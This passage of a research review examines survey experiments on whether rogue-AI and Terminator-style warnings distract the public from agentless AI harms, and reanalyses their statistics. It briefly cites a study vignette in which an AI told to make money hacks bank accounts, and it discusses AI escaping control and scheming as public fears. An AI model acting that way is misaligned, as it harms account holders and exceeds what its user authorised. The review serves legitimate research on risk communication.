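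Facebook users behaved much like Twitter users. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) examined all the links Americans shared on the site between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate change links fell by 80% as Covid spread in spring 2020, recovered briefly that autumn when wildfires and droughts broke records, then fell again.

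Some evidence favours a finite pool of worry. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) followed a panel of 7,998 Norwegians from January 2020 to January 2021. Older people were less worried about climate change than before the pandemic, according to Science Norway's headline on the study. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that when Covid surged, tweets about climate change contained fewer expressions of fear and anxiety, even after allowing for disasters, elections and media coverage. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. But the tone of tweets is an uncertain guide to how worried people are, because the most anxious users may have started tweeting about something else while still caring about the climate.

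On the rival account, worry about one danger raises worry about others. Tversky and Johnson presented an early version of this work at a conference as *Affect and the Perception of Risk* (1981), and the full report came out in 1983. People read a short newspaper-style story about somebody's death, then estimated how common various risks were. The sad story raised their estimates for many risks, about as much for risks unlike the one in the story as for similar ones. A happy story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount. The two psychologists concluded that the story had changed people's mood, and that the mood had affected every judgement that followed. If they were right, a frightening story about Skynet could make a reader worry more about both automated hiring and floods.

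Neither account was developed for two dangers that come from the same technology. Covid and climate change are largely separate problems, but the pandemic was plainly causing economic problems, and Sisco and colleagues found that attention to those rose with attention to Covid. News of a rogue agent might similarly bring attention to other AI dangers if people see a connection. They may well not see one, because a machine escaping its operators doesn't explain why five hiring systems reject the same applicant.

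Familiarity is another difference. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, too well established for a new crisis to displace. Hardly anyone has a settled worry about correlated error. A new fear might displace such a weak concern more easily, or there might be almost nothing to displace. Fear also can't easily spread to a danger a person has never heard of. In the 1983 experiments, the researchers named the risks they asked people to judge, but a newspaper reader has to think of them unaided.

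Researchers could separate these possibilities by having people read a rogue-AI story and then asking how worried they are about rogue AI, an AI failure with no villain, and something unrelated, such as floods. If the story raises worry about all three, mood is a likely cause. If it raises worry about both AI dangers but not about floods, readers have probably concluded that AI is more powerful or less well controlled than they had thought. Worry based on that conclusion would be more likely to last than worry caused by a mood, which passes quickly.

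### When the amount holds but the share falls

The Covid studies show why a single word like "distraction" can mislead. Suppose that a survey scores concern about each danger from 0 to 100. Concern about rogue AI starts at 40 and concern about agentless failure at 60, so agentless failure has 60% of the total. A news story then raises concern about rogue AI to 50. The table gives four possible results for agentless failure:

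| | Rogue AI | Agentless failure | Agentless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the story | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Concern unchanged | 50 | 60 | 54.5% |
| Concern falls | 50 | 55 | 52.4% |
| Concern rises a little | 50 | 65 | 56.5% |
| Concern rises in proportion | 50 | 75 | 60% |

Absolute crowding out occurs only in the row where concern about agentless failure falls from 60 to 55. If that concern stays at 60, its share of total concern still drops from 60% to 54.5%, which is relative crowding out. The share also falls when concern rises to 65, so a rogue-AI story can produce carry-over and relative crowding out at once. A researcher who reports only one of these effects could present the same result as good news or bad news, depending on which one they choose.

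Agentless failure's share of total worry may not matter much to how a person feels, because people can worry about two things at once and points on a survey scale don't add up the way hours or dollars do. The share matters when somebody has to divide a fixed amount. Suppose a parliamentary committee divides 100 hours for AI in proportion to public concern. If agentless failure's share falls from 60% to 54.5%, the committee will spend 5.5 fewer hours on it, even if public concern about it hasn't fallen.

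If parliament also responds to the alarm by giving the committee 110 hours, the committee again spends 60 hours on agentless failure, because 54.5% of 110 is 60. People who think that worries about AI reinforce one another are in effect assuming this kind of growth. It is plausible for research grants, since a frightened government can create a new fund, but much less plausible for a newspaper's front page, which stays the same size however alarming the news is.

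A front page may also have room for only one AI story, and the editor will pick the strongest. A small rise in the appeal of rogue-AI stories could therefore have no effect for months, then push other AI stories off the page entirely. The boring stories that Chubb and colleagues heard about are at a disadvantage in this competition. An escaped agent gives a reporter an event, a culprit and a date, which are all missing from gradual disempowerment and from a hiring system's routine mistakes.

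### Alarm that leads to the wrong remedy

More worry would still be of limited use if governments responded by funding only precautions against a rogue agent. Off switches, containment and tests for hidden aims make sense against an AI that schemes, but a society that depends on its AI systems can't switch them off without seriously harming itself.

Kulveit and colleagues propose different measures. They want researchers to track how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. They suggest limiting how much influence AI systems can accumulate, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or restricting what AI may own. They also want stronger ways for people to exert influence, such as faster and more representative democratic processes.

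The two lists overlap more than they first appear to. A fair way to judge the danger of remedy mismatch is to ask what each policy would do about each kind of failure:

| Measure | Against a rogue agent | Against agentless failure |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch and containment | Can stop a system before it gains power | Little help once people depend on the system |
| Tests for deception | May reveal a hidden aim | Little help, as there may be no hidden aim |
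| Trained staff who can take over the work | Make it affordable to switch the system off | Keep skills and influence in human hands |
| Limits on what AI may own or control | Leave a schemer with fewer resources | Slow the loss of economic influence |
| Incident reports that name the model | Bring escapes and break-ins to light | Show when many firms have the same fault |
| Several suppliers instead of one | Mixed: no single system runs everything, but there are more to guard | Can reduce shared errors, if the models really differ |

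Keeping staff in practice at doing tasks by hand protects against both a system that turns hostile and slow dependence on AI. A hospital that has dismissed everyone who could do a task by hand can still switch the system off, but doing so would harm patients. Keeping staff in practice is expensive, though, and rivals that don't do it will have lower costs. An official who thinks only about rogue machines might pay for an off switch but overlook the need for trained staff.

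In theory, some measures protect against both rogue AI and failures with no villain, but in practice they don't. A rule that a person must approve every important decision would stop a scheming system if that person checked carefully. But after 5,000 sound recommendations, most people check less carefully, and the safeguard weakens without anyone intending it.

Other remedies reduce one danger but worsen the other. One way to contain a dangerous system is to let only a few trusted bodies run powerful AI, perhaps under state control. But a government that controls the country's most productive machines comes close to the rentier state that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Spreading AI widely reduces that danger but makes containment harder.

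Bristow and colleagues find that people worried about extinction and people worried about AI's present harms support many of the same policies, and that both groups worry about competitive pressure and unaccountable companies. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. This agreement concerns extinction and present harms, so it may not extend to agentless failure. For instance, auditing each hiring system for bias would not reveal errors that the systems share.

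Gradual disempowerment also doesn't fit neatly into either camp. It could end in extinction, which concerns the Alignment camp, but it comes about through incentives and institutions, which the Ethics camp knows more about. While the field remains divided, each camp could easily regard the problem as the other's job. Bristow and colleagues hope that a less divided field would have more room for subjects that fit neither agenda.

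### What if rogue AI is the larger danger?

People who fear a rogue AI can answer most of this by saying that if a rogue system is by far the most likely way for AI to cause a catastrophe, attention should move towards it, and a smaller share for everything else is no loss. Bristow and colleagues report that some in Alignment compare working on algorithmic harms alone to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

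The logic is sound within its limits. It is reasonable for a serious danger to draw attention away from a minor one. The share of concern that agentless failure had before the story was not necessarily the right one, so a fall from 60% to 54.5% could be a correction. Calling the fall a harm requires a view about how dangerous each thing is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

But a film image would shift attention whether or not rogue AI was the larger danger. It works because it is vivid, and Chubb's interviewee warned against trusting vividness. Unless people also had good evidence for shifting their attention, it would end up in the right place only by luck.

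Work on a smaller danger can also reduce the chance of catastrophe more than the same work on a larger one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% from rogue AI and 5% from gradual disempowerment. Suppose too that hundreds of people already work on rogue AI, so that another year of effort would remove only a hundredth of that risk, while the same effort on gradual disempowerment, which is more neglected, would remove a tenth. The year of effort would then lower the risk from rogue AI by 0.1 percentage points or the risk from gradual disempowerment by 0.5. With other numbers, work on rogue AI would reduce risk more, and nobody has figures for either danger that both sides would accept.

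## Experiments with fiction, vivid stories and arguments about AI takeover

The earliest experiments, which concerned weapons, found that film imagery changed what the public thinks about machines very little, although both sides of the Terminator dispute assume that it has an effect.

Critics accuse the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban weapons that choose their own targets, of using its name to frighten people. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. One question, about letting machines choose targets, used dry military language for half the respondents and the phrase "lethal robots" for the other half. A second question, on the proposed ban, mentioned either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The answers hardly differed between wordings, and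 most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly.

With 500 people in each group, a survey can easily miss a difference of up to about six percentage points, so the label may have a small effect. But it can't explain why most Americans opposed the weapons.

One reader commented that the danger was the reverse, because a comic-book name makes a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and that the name seemed to have little effect either way. From talking to campaigners, she gathered that they had chosen it mainly to interest journalists, and she thought this had worked. If she was right, the name affected news coverage more than public opinion, much as Covid affected what people tweeted about more than what they worried about.

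In 2018 Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published an experiment on the films themselves, which they describe on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither the reminder nor the words "killer robots" made a significant difference to their views overall.

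Keen science fiction fans were more likely than other people to oppose the weapons, and more so if they had just answered the questions about films. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, and people who distrust machines may simply enjoy films about them. The effect of asking about films first is better evidence because Young and Carpenter varied the order of the questions, though it comes from a small part of the sample. It also counts against the idea that people who know film robots well will dismiss the danger as fiction.

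Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans dislike autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to films, and few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. But people don't always know where a worry came from, and reminding them of imagery that almost everybody has already seen is a weak test of its effect. Wording can change opinion when it gives people a reason. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a reply to Carpenter, reports that public support rises when a question presents the weapons as more necessary.

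Killer robots are only partly an example of rogue AI, because an army would deploy them on purpose. People can object to them without fearing that they will turn on their makers. The two experiments are evidence about whether film language frightens people or puts them off. They can't show whether it crowds out attention to other dangers from AI, because respondents didn't rate any.

### Skynet next to a warning

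*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing the effect of Terminator pictures. In March 2020 the researchers surveyed 1,936 American adults, all of whom read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both statements and some neither. The researchers varied the pictures separately, showing people either no pictures, the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly robots, or the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, funding it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (least support for AI) to 4 (most).

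Neither the pictures alone nor the warning alone made a significant difference. Support averaged 2.41 among people who read the warning and 2.50 among people who read neither statement. The combination of text and picture had a small effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful statement next to pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning next to pictures of Skynet and Ultron.

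People who saw the warning with pictures of Skynet supported AI less than other people who read the warning, the opposite of what we would expect if Terminator pictures made warnings look silly. If the groups were of similar size, the other three groups that read the warning averaged about 2.47, so support was about a quarter of a point lower with the film pictures. This comparison is less secure than it looks, because the Skynet group had the lowest score of sixteen, and the lowest score will usually be low partly by chance. Bingaman and colleagues tested whether text and pictures interact in general, but did not report a test of this particular pair.

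They suggest that people may not have known how to interpret the pictures until the text gave them a meaning. That would help explain how a Terminator still could have little effect alone but strengthen an explicit warning, which is how Yglesias's script would use it. However, the score measures support for AI, and someone can oppose AI without fearing it. The survey also took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out, when most people had less experience of AI to compare with the films.

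### Full-length articles

Because a one-sentence warning is weak, later researchers tried longer texts. In a survey experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, and some also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. The risk article lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as the benefits article raised them. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and slightly reduced trust in science.

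The article mentioned surveillance, errors, unfeeling robots and students who might never learn to write, so the study is mainly about present harms. The last topic is close to drift, but the researchers couldn't separate its effect from the effects of the others.

The comparison is also flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to read. The control group had 1,330 people, but the two article groups had only 877 and 829. If the time limit caused this gap in size, the people who stayed were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which could explain some of the difference in results.

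Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, tested articles about AI catastrophes caused either by people misusing AI or by systems escaping control. One version was frightening, one was hopeful, and one moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them. The frightening version raised perceived risk the most, even though readers found it less credible. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the existential risk extremely low, and 9% of them called it extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

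This is direct evidence that a warning can lose credibility and still leave people more worried. Doubts about the article reduced its effect but did not eliminate it. The hopeful version won at least as much support for regulation, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. The experiment was part of a master's dissertation whose author called it highly imperfect, and the articles differed in more than their emotional tone. The experiment also did not test Terminator imagery.

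In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a "Doomsday" group of 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One excerpt said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The paper reports Bayes factors. A factor of 10 means that the data are ten times more likely if there was a change than if there was none.

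Readers became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on society (the factor in favour of a change was about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (about 37). The result was inconclusive on whether humans would lose control of AI, although that question was much closer to the articles' subject.

This may be due to the questionnaire. The questions about loss of control were different before and after the reading, which could have hidden a change in participants' views. The questions about safety testing also differed, and the second set was harder, which could have produced some of the apparent change. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because it rests on a single question asked both times.

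The Doomsday group also answered questions about whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers, experts and human company. Taken together, the answers favoured no change by about seven to one. The warning of catastrophe therefore neither raised nor lowered people's expectation that AI would take over human work. This is weak evidence against both absolute crowding out and carry-over, but the questions covered what people expected or preferred, and someone can expect AI to replace teachers without minding.

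### A victim instead of a villain

Stories about AI can be vivid without a rogue machine. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study, led by Tabi Ward for an honours thesis, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story. The stories dealt with biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

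People became more concerned after reading any of the stories, and the versions with a single victim raised concern slightly more. The estimated difference was 0.06, which is small but unlikely to be chance. About two thirds of it went together with how vivid readers found the story. Whether the danger seemed controllable explained almost nothing. (A caption in the write-up states that readers found the victim stories less vivid, but this contradicts both the text and the analysis, and is probably a slip.)

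Ward and her colleagues varied the victim, but they didn't vary vividness separately. A story about one person may also be easier to read or more likely to arouse sympathy, and either could raise both vividness and concern. Their analysis is consistent with vividness raising concern but doesn't prove that it does.

The most compelling story, and the only hypothetical one, was about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. So a hypothetical story can move people, though the villain here was a person who misused the technology. Nobody in the study read about an AI takeover, and a reader of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* on the forum LessWrong doubted that the result would apply to one. The reader thought that describing an AI catastrophe in too much detail seems to backfire.

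The result is more encouraging for failures that no agent intends. A story about biased facial recognition can name a victim even if there is no villain. A journalist could also follow one good applicant whom every employer's screening system rejects for the same reason. Gradual disempowerment is harder to portray this way, because a person who slowly loses influence along with everybody else may not notice a particular loss.

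### When the machine acts on its own

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to isolating the effect of the agent itself by varying how independent an imaginary assistant called Corion seemed. In their first experiment, 254 Americans read either that Corion could not act independently or that it acted "completely independently from others in the world". The independent Corion did nothing sinister. It switched itself on when a cool breeze came in and stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat.

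Readers of that version rated AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but their support for bans on advanced AI did not change significantly. In a second experiment, with 256 people, a Corion that could feel pleasure raised perceived harm by a similar amount and also raised support for bans. Across all four experiments, with 2,702 people, autonomy increased the sense of threat more than sentience did, but it had no effect on policy preferences. One of the bans concerned AI-enhanced humans, which is not an obvious response to an assistant that reads about the weather.

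A story about one independent machine made people warier of AI as a whole, which is some evidence of carry-over. The researchers didn't ask what kind of harm people had in mind, so the extra worry may have been entirely about rogue machines. People also assumed that the autonomous Corion had much more capacity to feel, which could explain some of the effect on perceived harm.

Most writers who make AI sound like an agent do it less openly, with verbs such as "think" and "decide". Hou and colleagues tested such wording on 718 people in the main part of their experiment. One version of a text stated that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models. Some participants read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. When the results for both technologies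 were combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on nearly every measure, including loss of control and responsibility for harm. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* reports that German readers of a news-style article trusted AI more if the article stressed progress instead of risk, and more still if it used machine-like terms. Such wording may affect whether people trust an AI system without affecting whether they expect to lose control of it.

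A good explanation of AI can also make people less likely to see it as conscious. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested several definitions and found that two of them reduced people's focus on AI as sentient and helped them understand that it detects patterns in data. That understanding is probably also a better starting point for seeing why many systems make the same mistake.

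When a story shows an AI choosing a harmful method by itself, people blame the AI more than the user. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, and the AI hacked bank accounts to do it. On average, they rated the AI 78 out of 100 for blame and the user 45, and they rated the AI 80 for causing the harm and the user 42.

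Everyone read the same story, so this study alone can't show how people would have responded to a less independent AI. Participants also didn't rate the developer. Still, the study suggests how remedy mismatch could begin, because people who blame the machine may ask for a better machine and overlook the bank's security or the company that released the AI. In the Doomsday group, by contrast, the evidence was against any shift in how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers. Alarm about AI catastrophe does not seem to make people excuse the humans involved, at least in the everyday cases that Hou and colleagues asked about.

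### Audiences before and after

Other researchers have asked the same people about AI risk before and after a warning, without a control group. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, did this with an online questionnaire in the United States and the Netherlands for its study *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Every participant received the same intervention. The researchers also tested whether age, gender, education, country and field of work affected how well the communication worked.

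With this design, the warning is only one possible reason for a change. Answering the first questionnaire makes people think about the subject, and some will guess what the researchers hope to find. Suppose concern rises from 40 to 50 points among people who read a warning. If it also rose from 40 to 46 in a control group that read something unrelated, the warning would account for only four of the ten points. Without the control group, all ten would seem to come from the warning. The rise in concern after each of Ward's stories has the same weakness, though her comparison between victims and statistics does not.

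*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

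Both surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, mostly because people chose from broad bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the middle answer moved up one band. After the event, 29 people gave a higher answer, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change.

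Among the 15 people who said they had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. Kestin and Soares conclude that such events mostly affect newcomers. However, they asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, and people whose views had just changed may have decided in hindsight that they had known very little.

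The researchers were also the two people on stage, so the audience may have wanted to be polite. The surveys were anonymous, which should help a little. Missing answers are probably a smaller problem. The 40 people who completed only the first survey would have had to lower their estimates by an average of about 14 points to cancel the rise among those who completed both.

The bigger problem is that the audience was unrepresentative. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people in the sample already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls with the same wording. People who find the idea ridiculous seldom attend lectures about it, and only about six people in the sample had not already agreed. The event shows that an interested audience can become somewhat more worried, but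 it could hardly have detected dismissal among people inclined to ridicule the idea.

### Dismissal and agentless failure

No warning or film image in these experiments made people less worried on average. The clearest evidence against a large backlash is that fewer people called the risk extremely low after reading about AI catastrophe. The evidence about film imagery is more limited. In Carpenter's survey, the words "killer robots" had almost no effect, and in the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, support for AI was lowest when Skynet appeared next to a warning.

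A steady average could still hide fans who became more worried and sceptics who became less so. Hardly any of these researchers asked readers about Piper's concerns, which are whether a warning seemed silly and whether they thought less of the person who gave it. None tested a speaker who used the Terminator comparison. Most also measured opinion straight after the reading, so they would have missed any later change, such as a frightened reader joking about the article a few days later.

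None of the studies measured concern about drift, correlated error or gradual disempowerment as separate dangers. Kestin and Soares came closest by asking about "severe disempowerment", but they combined it with extinction in one question and asked it after a talk about superintelligence. Hou and colleagues asked whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Respondents who agreed could have been thinking of a machine that resists or of a hospital that can no longer work without AI. The headline experiment by Hoes and Gilardi did measure concern about other dangers, but it asked about present harms.

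## The test of whether apocalyptic headlines distract from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI catastrophe and then asked them about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They preregistered their hypotheses for all three experiments and concluded that the headlines made catastrophe seem more possible without reducing concern about present harms.

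### What people read and what they rated

Participants in three of the groups saw five headlines, each with the opening lines of its article. One group's headlines were about existential threats from AI, another's about immediate risks and a third's about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in how sensational they sounded. The experiments therefore tested sober reports of catastrophe rather than Terminator-style imagery.

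Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. No participant was in more than one experiment.

| Experiment | Date in 2024 | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 Americans | Capability |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood and impact |
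| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 Americans | Capability, likelihood and impact |

The capability question was how likely people thought it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. After the first experiment, the researchers realised that the answers might mix up how probable a problem was with how serious it was, so they separated the two. They measured likelihood by asking whether an outcome would occur within ten years, and impact by asking how significant it would be if it did. In the first two experiments, people rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome (catastrophe, present harms and benefits). In the third, they rated all the statements.

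None of these questions measures how worried people are. Someone can think AI will probably eliminate many jobs, and that this would be significant, without being worried about it. The conclusion about "concern" is an inference from the ratings, though a fairly natural one.

### The results

The article gives the average change in each rating and its P-value, which is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. These two numbers are enough to calculate an approximate 95% interval. In the third experiment, for example, the rating for the impact of present harms rose by 0.11, with a P-value of 0.45. That P-value puts the estimate about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.15. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40.

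The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance, so they also adjusted the P-values upwards. The last column gives the adjusted values.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe** | | | | | |
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48* | 0.00 |
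| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42* | 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| **Present harms** | | | | | |
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31* | 0.00 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13* | 0.051 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
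| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

(An asterisk marks the widest interval that fits a P-value printed as 0.00, which could be anything below 0.005. The true interval may be narrower.)

The headlines clearly made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, at least on the five-point scale. But participants in the third experiment still rated present harms as more likely than a catastrophe, and rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

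The article reports ratings for present harms only as a group, so the published averages wouldn't show whether a fall in the rating for biased decisions had cancelled out a rise in the rating for job losses.

### How large a fall could the experiments have missed?

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there was no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. The interval helps to tell these apart. In the third experiment, the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.18 points in ratings of either the likelihood or the impact of present harms. That is 2% of the ten-point scale's range, so a large effect on opinion looks unlikely.

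But the headlines also had only a small effect on their own subject, raising AI's rating for catastrophe by 0.31 on a scale of the same length. A fall of 0.18 in the rating for present harms would be more than half as large as that rise. An experiment with a standard error of 0.15 detects a true fall of 0.3 only about half the time, and less often once the P-values are adjusted.

The second experiment is harder to reconcile with the article's title. After reading about catastrophe, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, and the true fall could have been as large as 0.7. Hoes and Gilardi call this a trend because the adjusted P-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A P-value of 0.051 is almost as strong evidence of an effect as one of 0.049. The main reason to doubt the fall is that the third experiment, partly meant as a replication, found a small rise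 instead.

The two results are 0.53 points apart, a gap that chance alone would produce only about once in a hundred pairs of experiments. It could still be chance, since the table allows several such comparisons and this is the most striking. Half the people in the second experiment were British, so nationality might matter. Another difference is that everyone in the third experiment, including the control group, rated every statement about catastrophe. If thinking about catastrophe makes bias look less serious, rating those statements may have had some of the same effect on the control group as the headlines had on the others, which would hide the difference between them.

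A plain average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.16, with an interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.05. It is rough because the samples and procedures differed, but it is a better guide than either result alone. The paper's summary of its results, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction, is accurate, but the title and abstract are more definite.

### Crowding out and carry-over

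The evidence is mostly against absolute crowding out. Six of the seven measures of present harms rose, although several come from the same people answering different questions, so they aren't independent confirmations. The exception is in the second experiment, where the perceived impact of present harms fell while their perceived likelihood rose by 0.36. If both changes are real, people came to see these harms as more probable but less serious. This is plausible, because a biased hiring system may look minor beside the end of humanity. It would also mean that a single headline can produce carry-over on one question and crowding out on another.

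Relative crowding out looks more likely. In all three cases where the article gives both figures, AI's rating for catastrophe rose more than its rating for present harms, and catastrophe generally started from a lower rating, so the share belonging to present harms must have fallen. In the third experiment, for example, the headlines would raise hypothetical ratings of 7 for present harms and 5 for catastrophe on the ten-point scale to 7.14 and 5.31, and the share of present harms would fall from 58.3% to 57.3%.

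The shift is tiny, and the article doesn't report whether the difference between the two rises was larger than chance would produce. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes. Ranking forces people to choose, so it would be a better test of relative crowding out, but the article gives no figures for it.

One result clearly supports carry-over. In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe made AI seem more capable of causing present harms, and this effect was about two thirds as large as their effect on how capable AI seemed of causing catastrophe. The rise on the same scale in the third experiment was smaller and wasn't significant after the adjustment. A blog post about the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, makes the stronger claim that the catastrophe headlines raised concern about immediate risks at least as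 much as headlines about those risks did.

That may be too generous, because the control group read nothing. Any five news items about AI, even cheerful ones, might remind people that the technology is powerful and so raise their estimate of what it could do. Comparing readers of the catastrophe headlines with readers of the benefits headlines would help separate the effect of the warning from the effect of reading about AI at all.

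In the first two experiments, the researchers also asked people how important they thought other societal issues were. The answers would help to show whether any carry-over extends beyond AI, but the article again lists the question without giving the result. It also gives no results for the questions about signing a petition for responsible AI and supporting AI policies, which might have shown whether the headlines changed what people wanted done.

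### From present harms to failures that nobody intends

The headlines were about catastrophe, which doesn't always involve a rogue agent. Gilardi had earlier co-written an article on the stories people tell about AI. *New publication* (2024), from the University of Stuttgart's IRIS, summarises the article's definition of the existential-risk story as a warning about systems "beyond human control". That is closer to rogue AI than a bare statement about extinction, but people can also lose control of a system just by depending on it.

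Most of the harms that people rated are poor stand-ins for failures that have no villain. Bias comes closest, since a system can reproduce prejudice from its data without anybody intending it, and a separate result for bias would have been the most useful number in the study. Even that result would not cover the same applicant failing everywhere, which is what distinguishes correlated error. Hoes and Gilardi found that people's answers about catastrophe and about present harms formed separate clusters. Nobody knows whether gradual disempowerment would join one of these clusters or form a third.

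People also had firm views about present harms before they saw any headline. Firm concern may survive competition that would displace weaker concern, as concern about climate change seems to have survived Covid. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a catastrophe tied to one event is easier to imagine and communicate than harm that builds up through repeated use, such as flattery from chatbots or gradual loss of privacy, so the gradual harm may get less attention. Such harm is also hard to assess, because it can accumulate without any one event clearly breaking a rule. The paper gives this as a reason to expect neglect but doesn't measure how much attention either danger gets, so the experiments neither support nor refute its argument.

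The exposure was also brief. Participants read five headlines once, but by 2024 they had lived through decades of films about hostile machines and more than a year of warnings since ChatGPT came out. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists *The Matrix*, *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina* among the stories through which the public already imagines losing control of AI. The control group had grown up with those stories too. If the stories had already drawn attention away from duller dangers, both groups would have started with the same bias, and comparing them would show almost none of that effect. The Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied gave people a much longer exposure, but their survey didn't cover present harms.

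### Objections since publication

In the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says in more cautious terms than the paper's title that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. Gilardi adds that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

The same announcement says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the main finding but objects to that reading. People rated catastrophe as less likely, which is reasonable when bias and misinformation are already happening, but that doesn't mean they care about it less. A homeowner may think a burst pipe is much more likely than a fire and still be more afraid of the fire. The objection seems right, especially since participants rated the impact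 of present and catastrophic risks about equally.

A commenter on the post suggested that the finding may hold only for people with a superficial interest in AI, because those committed to one camp often dismiss the other. This matters for policy, since committed people write the briefings and run the campaigns. Hoes and Gilardi sampled the general public, so their results can't show whether the commenter is right.

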